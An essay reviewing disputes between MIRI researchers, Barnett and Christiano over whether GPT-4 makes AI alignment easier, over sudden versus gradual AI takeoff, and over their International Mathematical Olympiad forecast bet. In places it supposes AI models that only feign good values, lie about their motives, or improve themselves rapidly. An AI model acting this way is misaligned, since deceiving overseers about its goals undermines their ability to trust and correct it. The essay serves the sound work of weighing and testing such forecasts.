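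Bensinger also explained what Soares had meant by extracting preferences from a model of a human. A programmer would look inside an AI, find the part that represents a person's preferences, and connect it to the AI's own goals. Asking GPT-4 a question involves none of these steps. The connection would also have to keep working if the AI changed how it describes the world. In a simpler example from the paper, programmers teach an AI to value diamonds by identifying carbon atoms in its picture of the world. If the AI learns nuclear physics and begins to describe everything as protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms to value.

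When Barnett explained the difference between a usable value function and mere understanding, Bensinger said he now saw the point. He still didn't think MIRI had considered such a function an important part of the problem. People could already consult a human, he said, so he didn't see what consulting an AI would add. Barnett thought having the function in a computer was considerably more valuable.

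Bensinger conceded that "value specification" was a confusingly vague phrase. MIRI had reluctantly adopted it in 2014 for whatever would remain of alignment once people could reliably make an AI maximise something simple like diamonds. MIRI thought of this remainder as a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the problem. Bensinger also said that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, roughly the problem of making an AI care about the goal its makers chose.

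### What Soares says he predicted

Soares recalled that in late 2021 or early 2022, some people from OpenAI or perhaps Anthropic suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He predicted that these would be no harder for a model than other questions, so he saw little reason to change his mind when GPT-4 turned out to be good at them.

Soares is denying surprise here, although people sometimes list the remark with MIRI's admissions. It is also consistent with Bensinger's concession about how early language ability arrived, because Soares was comparing two kinds of questions, not predicting when a model would answer either.

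Soares has some written support. In a 2022 essay, before GPT-4 came out, he wrote that it was easy to get GPT-3 to give the approved answers to simple moral word problems, and that MIRI had never thought this was the hard part. But both the essay and the conversation came after GPT-3. One reviewer of Barnett's post pointed out that Barnett was describing a change of mind between about 2007 and 2023, and that someone who had already changed his mind because of GPT-3 would not be surprised again by GPT-4. Soares's prediction is good evidence of what he expected in 2022, but weak evidence of what he or Yudkowsky believed ten years earlier.

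### Two meanings of "human values"

After reading the whole discussion, one commenter suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the other commenters meant what people say when someone asks what they value or what they would do in a given situation. MIRI's people meant what humanity would want after learning far more and thinking far longer. GPT-4 can report values of the first kind, as can almost any adult. Finding those of the second kind would require new moral ideas, which the commenter thought was about as hard as original science and well beyond GPT-4. (The commenter was not sure that the second definition made sense at all.)

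Soares's replies fit this suggestion. He said the hard part was singling out something "robustly worth optimizing for", and that nobody can do this by answering ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person. When Barnett asked whether ordinary people could single it out, Soares said they could not do so directly, but that careful people could do it indirectly by telling an AI to work out what humans would want on reflection. He thought GPT-4's imperfect model of a human would be much worse to point to than a real human, because small errors in how the model reflects could lead to a very different future.

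Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do but models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the coming models to invent the indirect approach on their own. This is a real prediction, but as Soares partly admitted, it doesn't fit the dispute well, because the test is whether a model can have an original idea in philosophy, and most people would fail it too.

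Barnett replied that MIRI did not always demand the higher standard. Yudkowsky has written that by alignment he means only an AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not one that agrees perfectly with human values. On Arbital he also recommended first building an AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harming the patients. Describing such a task safely should take much less than a complete theory of what is good, though the Arbital page called this "still difficult". Barnett thinks GPT-4 represents a good deal of progress on it, since it can carry out small tasks sensibly and ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous.

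A commenter who tried to explain MIRI's view replied that a lower standard doesn't remove the main difficulty. He imagined an enormous computer that simulates universes particle by particle and answers moral questions by reporting what the simulated people would say. It would answer as well as people do, but its makers could search all its workings and find nothing labelled "good", or even "don't kill everyone", that they could set as an AI's goal. The problem is probably less hopeless with real language models, since they seem to use many of the same concepts as people. How far that helps depends on whether researchers can find those concepts inside a network and make them its goals, which can't be learned from the network's answers.

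### How each side fares against the old texts

Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that, long before GPT-4, MIRI distinguished between an AI understanding human values and caring about them. The distinction appears in the 2014 agenda and the story about smiles, and Barnett agrees that MIRI always made it.

Barnett is right that MIRI also said that specifying human values was hard. In a later agenda, from 2017, MIRI wrote that it was implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine "even for simple tasks". MIRI proposed having AI learn values from examples, which is close to what happened. An early version of Soares's paper also supports Barnett, because in its abstract Soares assumed that the machine would act as programmed and that the problem was what people program. Soares defended himself by quoting the abstract of the later version, which does support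 him, because it is about a machine that understands its makers' intentions and may still not act on them.

Yudkowsky's "always in every instance" is an overstatement. The clearest counterexample, which Barnett's post does not use, is a forum comment Yudkowsky wrote well before GPT-3 about an AI that would only tell people what effects a plan would have. He doubted that it would know which effects to mention. For example, it might not know that his grandmother's music collection mattered if a plan to rescue her from a fire would destroy it. He called this a large problem of "understanding-the-human's-utility-function". Such an AI needs to predict what people care about, so here he was worried about prediction. When a critic raised the comment in 2022, Soares agreed that GPT-3 already understood enough for problems of this sort. He read the old example as being about how hard it is to specify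 exactly what you want, but said this reading might be ahistorical.

The weak point in Barnett's argument is his standard for success. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a category like "good" "can't be fully delineated in any training data" people could give a young AI, because people have not imagined most of the borderline cases. He clearly wanted more than average human judgement, at least for an AI that would run the world. GPT-4 meets Barnett's standard but falls far short of Yudkowsky's, and MIRI does not use either standard consistently in its texts.

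How much MIRI's leaders should change their minds also depends on how large a part of alignment they thought specifying human values was. Soares recalled estimating that aiming an AI at anything at all was 80% or more of the problem, which leaves at most 20% for choosing the target. If GPT-4 had done half of that remaining work, alignment would be about a tenth easier by his estimate, which is much less than many of Barnett's readers hoped for. But Soares also said he usually introduced the subject by describing how fragile human values are, because most audiences think of that problem first, so people who came to believe it was the main problem were following the emphasis of his talks.

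### Whether models act on the values they state

Elsewhere, Barnett goes further and suggests that GPT-4 may care about human values as well as understand them. He grants that it might only be predicting human morality, or lying about its motives, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour is real and carries over to new situations much as a person's would. He doesn't think this proves that smarter AIs will be easy to align. One reader who shares much of MIRI's view agreed that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. This reader's concern is whether a much more powerful AI would still care when working towards a goal for a long time. The reader would be more hopeful if developers could build models that keep their principles however cleverly they are prompted.

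Tests of moral judgement cannot show whether Barnett is right about caring. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes a study that compared how people and four AI models (GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude) answered ethical dilemmas. The study found signs that the models follow something like Isaac Asimov's rule against harming humans. But a model can give such answers because it cares about the rule or because it predicts that people will approve of them. To find out which, researchers would have to watch what a model does when breaking the rule would help it finish a task.

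## What the surprise implies about sudden or gradual progress

GPT-4 could bear on how suddenly AI will advance even if it has no bearing on whether AI will be safe. In a forum discussion of the Fridman interview, one listener quoted the exchange about general intelligence and argued that Yudkowsky now thought AI looked more like a slow takeoff than he had expected. In that exchange, Yudkowsky said he had expected a series of separate discoveries and a clearer arrival of general intelligence. He told Patel much the same when he described GPT-4's long stay in a "near-human space".

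The listener was right about progress up to human level, but takeoff starts at roughly that point. An AI might spend ten years near human level and then pass far beyond it in a month. Yudkowsky told neither interviewer that he now expected takeoff to be slow.

Yudkowsky had, however, named a relevant test in advance. In a September 2021 chat, while arguing about takeoff with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, he said that if GPT-style systems stalled and needed a new kind of design to get much further, this would favour the view that humans differ from apes in quality and not just in brain size. The leap from apes to humans is his main evidence that general intelligence has a core, so a stall would have supported that idea too.

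A test that would support a theory if it came out one way has to count against it if it comes out the other way. Suppose a stall had a 60% chance if there is a core and a 30% chance if there isn't. No stall then has a 40% chance with a core and 70% without, so someone who began 90% sure of the core should end at

0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.84.

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the update doesn't depend on them. GPT-4 could do much more than GPT-3, probably with much the same design, so by his own test Yudkowsky should have become a little less sure of the core.

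Christiano had complained that the test was vague, since OpenAI had already made small design changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky answered that those didn't count, but he would not say which changes would count, because he didn't want to help anyone make them. So nobody else can apply his test with much confidence to later models, which developers also train to reason at length before answering.

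### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Yudkowsky replied to Patel that people can always draw a smooth line through progress afterwards, even though the abilities arrived in jumps. He had made an early form of this argument about the game of Go in the 2021 chat.

Christiano thought that DeepMind's Go programs had been less of a jump than Yudkowsky believed. Go programs had improved by about one stone, a unit of handicap, each year from 1980 to 2015, and he first estimated that DeepMind's best program was five or six years ahead of schedule. Two hours later he redid the sum in Elo points, a rating based on wins and losses. The program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had delivered

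3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

in about five years. Christiano settled on roughly ten years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched after the fact for a measure that made the result look predictable. He was wrong about Christiano's graph, because it dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But his general complaint is partly justified, because Christiano's estimate of the jump nearly doubled when he changed the unit. Ten years ahead of schedule is also a large jump by most standards. Christiano attributed the jump to how few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind did. He expected big jumps in neglected fields, but very few in AI by the time it could transform the world, because the field would be crowded by then.

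For language models, the smooth curve is the loss, or the closely related perplexity. The forum thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* takes its title from a comment, apparently Christiano's, that GPT-3 fitted his expectations far better than Yudkowsky's. One reader replied that perplexity gives "a precise answer to the wrong question". The reader accepted ratings as a fair measure of progress in Go, where winning is the whole aim, but pointed out that nobody has a rating for the ability to take over the world.

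A smooth curve and a sudden ability can easily be the same event. Let x be the logarithm (base 10) of the computing power used in training, and suppose that a network's chance of getting a sum right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − x₀))),

where x₀ is the point at which it gets half of them right. With a tenth of that computing power it gets about 2% right, and with ten times as much it gets about 98%. The curve has no break in it. But if a company trains one model at each of those two sizes and none in between, its users will see the ability appear from nowhere. Something like this happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic.

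So Christiano could call progress continuous, Yudkowsky could say it came in jumps, and both could be describing the same models accurately. For safety, it matters more whether anyone gets a warning. In the example, researchers would have seen the ability coming if they had trained a few models of intermediate size and tested them on sums, but not if they had watched only the loss or never thought to test sums. Yudkowsky's point about hindsight is therefore a good argument against relying on loss curves for reassurance, but it isn't evidence that a takeoff will be fast.

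### Christiano's smooth path

Christiano expected GPT-3's successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level because he didn't think GPT-3 lacked any core of generality. In late 2021 he said he expected more layers, known training methods and simple ways of using extra computing power at run time to make AI continuously better at proving theorems, learning new skills and automating research. He thought that in five years it would do all of these badly and none at human level.

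He also gave about a 10% chance that within those five years there would be an AI that he and Yudkowsky both judged to be on track to improve itself and eventually foom. It would propose and test changes to itself, but for a long time it would do so rather like a dumb though unusually conscientious child. He thought Yudkowsky would find this part least plausible.

Christiano therefore expected an explosion of some kind as well. He suggested asking of any AI how long it would take to foom if people left it to work alone, and he guessed that this time would halve every year. An AI that could do it in two years (17,520 hours) would then come before one that could do it in two hours by

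log₂(17,520 / 2) ≈ 13 years.

He ruled out a two-hour foom because he thought a slower one would have happened long before. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first but didn't accept that it had to come more than two years earlier.

Cotra thought Yudkowsky and Christiano really differed over how the time a system would take to foom would change as AI improved. A system like GPT-3 would never foom however long it ran, so its time to foom is infinite, but at some point that time becomes finite. She took Yudkowsky to expect it to drop straight to something short, and Christiano to expect it to start long and shrink year by year. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

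In another exchange that November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how a takeoff would start. Yudkowsky compared it to adding a missing gear to a machine, after which "things start to happen", rather than turning a dial up by 50% and getting everything 50% faster. He allowed that the machine might move slowly at first, with people still pushing it along.

GPT-4 looks more like gradual progress than a sudden breakthrough. It was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and nobody had to discover a missing component to build it. But the theory that AI will leap forward once someone adds a missing component doesn't specify how good AI can get before then, so Yudkowsky could keep the theory and hold it with slightly less confidence. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay, goes further, arguing that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists, that no one has discovered it yet, and that it will belong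 to a future kind of AI that arrives suddenly. If language models never had this core, their smooth progress is weak evidence about an AI that does. But this defence has to treat every new thing language models learn to do as something that doesn't need the core.

### The shortage of near-term predictions

Christiano's main complaint in these talks was that Yudkowsky expected AI to be unlike other technologies but would not predict any difference that people could observe before the end. He offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably in AI, and expected to do better in nearly every category. Yudkowsky replied that, on his view, the near future is unpredictable with rare exceptions. He also found it hard to name an event that Christiano would have strong opinions about, because Christiano kept saying the present was too unlike the conditions his own view covered.

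In November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from far less practice than its predecessors, and wrote that the result, if true, seemed to plainly refute Christiano's view. Gwern then estimated that the earlier program would have needed about four times as much practice to match it. Christiano answered that AI had also improved at this task by a factor of two or four in each of the previous years, and that few people had been working on it. Yudkowsky agreed that a factor of four over two years was ordinary progress and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point".

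Christiano was right that a view which allows almost anything should lose credit each time something ordinary happens. If Christiano gives an ordinary result a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 70%, each ordinary result multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by

0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29,

and ten independent ones multiply them by about 12. People rarely count such results because nothing memorable happens. Yudkowsky's occasional success with a surprising event has to be set against all of them, and neither man kept a list.

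### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree to compare one forecast, with no money involved. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems over two days and four and a half hours each day. In February 2022, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. He put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

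Christiano and Yudkowsky both reached their numbers by adjusting earlier estimates, not from a theory of intelligence. Christiano started lower, then went through ten past contests. He judged that a very good theorem-proving program might plausibly win two of them, that four would be tough, and that gold was unlikely in the other four. Yudkowsky saw that a forecasting site gave a similar event 8%, thought this was far too low, and doubled it.

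Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted stricter rules on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Only complete solutions would count. The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems and could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. The deadline was somewhat unclear, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but the result came early enough that this didn't matter.

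In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened. The evidence this gives for Yudkowsky over Christiano is

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

which means that someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

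One bit of evidence would only move someone who thought Christiano ten times as reliable as Yudkowsky to thinking him five times as reliable. Yudkowsky also thought the event would probably not happen, so it's wrong to say he predicted it. Christiano first suggested that observers should double the weight they gave Yudkowsky if he won, then withdrew the advice after a reader objected that neither man had given the question much thought.

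Christiano expected to learn more about takeoff than about Yudkowsky. He wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. It would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on slow, smooth scaling. But he warned that the result would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving.

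The medal exaggerates the jump. In 2024, DeepMind's programs scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. The 2025 systems scored 35 within the time limit. Going by medals alone, an ability seems to have appeared within a year, but the difference in points is equivalent to solving one more problem. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what in his view ruled out theorem proving being solved with one shocking headline and then another a year later. Nothing in Christiano's view ruled this out, and progress roughly followed that pattern.

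Christiano had separately put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, which never happened under his rules. Neither 2025 system solved problem 6. DeepMind had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rules counted problem 3 as the hardest that year because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this event, so the result doesn't favor Christiano over him.

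The bet understates how much the method surprised him. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a conventional theorem prover in an easy year, but the winning systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose. He blamed his error partly on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of one's own subject, and partly on Yudkowsky picking the topic on which they most disagreed. He also said that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

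### Conversation without science

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that it would be "quite weird" to live for long with AGIs that could converse and were ambitious enough to run corporations but were poor at science. This is one of his few remarks about what would happen along the way, and by December 2026 events had partly tested it.

ChatGPT held humanlike conversations from November 2022, but for the next two or three years systems like it contributed little to science by themselves. Yudkowsky had required ambition as well as conversation, and no chatbot of 2023 could have run a company, so the chatbots' weakness at science did not prove him wrong. By 2026 AI agents could work alone on long projects, and they were no longer poor at science.

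The combination he called weird has hardly occurred. His expectation survived largely because of the condition about corporations, which excluded the fluent but unambitious machines that people got. Bensinger said he and Yudkowsky had failed to predict those machines. Their arrival supports the view that AI will take longer to pass through the human range, gaining skills years apart, but it is not evidence of how fast AI will move once it has all of them.

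It is also unclear whether AI is good at science in the sense Yudkowsky meant. He had told Ngo that deep science includes working out which questions to ask and inventing new ways to represent them, so solving problems posed by others would not be enough. In the same conversation, they considered whether a later GPT might write correct scientific papers. Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not, and he was right. He thought much the same of a GPT-5 that was only a larger GPT-3. Looking five years ahead, he could not rule out an AI that did science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

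Those five years ended in late 2026, and today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, look a little like that description. If their thinking is shallow, shallow thinking can do much more than he expected. If it is deep, developers reached depth by extending the methods behind GPT-3, without the sudden change he associated with it. Either answer counts somewhat against his view, but nobody can measure depth in a way that would show which is correct.

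### Theorem proving and full AGI

Soares made a bolder claim in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the 2021 response that Yudkowsky excerpted at the start of his group chat. He thought "good" versions of programming and theorem proving were already "a hair's breadth" from full AGI, and stressed that bad versions didn't count.

AI can now prove theorems well, at least by the standard Christiano and Yudkowsky chose. The systems that reached gold in 2025 wrote complete proofs for problems they had never seen, within the time human contestants get. Programming is close behind. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishes jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

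Whether Soares was right depends on what happens next and on what he meant. If he meant that few technical steps would remain, the Olympiad result doesn't show how many there are. If he meant that little time would remain, the 17 months from that result to December 2026 may count a little against him, though he could reply that a school contest is too low a bar for "good" theorem proving. People also disagree about whether the best systems of 2026 are already AGI. The claim would clearly be wrong if AI proved great theorems for years but still couldn't do many things that ordinary people can. That would also be evidence against the core, because it would mean that AI could do some of the hardest human thinking without having general intelligence.

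Yudkowsky had been more guarded. In 2021 Ngo predicted that mathematics, like Go, would yield to shallow methods. Yudkowsky said he had the same sense, though he thought mathematics was perhaps not as shallow as Go. He would have been very surprised if matching the best human mathematicians proved harder than inventing nanotechnology. The Olympiad gold came before nanotechnology, so it fits the order he expected, although a school contest is a much lower standard than the best human mathematicians. But if mathematics is shallow, being good at it is weaker evidence that AGI is near, and Soares's claim loses much of its support.

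The gold medal, which very few people could win, also counts against Christiano's forecast in late 2021 that AI would still be below human level at theorem proving five years later. He had assumed that AI would improve only through more layers and known methods, and it is debatable whether the training behind reasoning models goes beyond that. Even so, Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, underestimated how good AI would become in this field.

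Yudkowsky expected AI to reach this level later than it did, but that doesn't make him wrong about how suddenly progress comes. In early 2022 an OpenAI program had solved two Olympiad problems, and gold came about three and a half years later, with a near miss in between. Even a faster rise would not have distinguished his view from Paul Christiano's. Yudkowsky treated the couple of years that DeepMind's Go programs needed to pass the best humans as a model for fast progress, but Cotra had pointed out in 2021 that a couple of years was also "basically what Paul believes".
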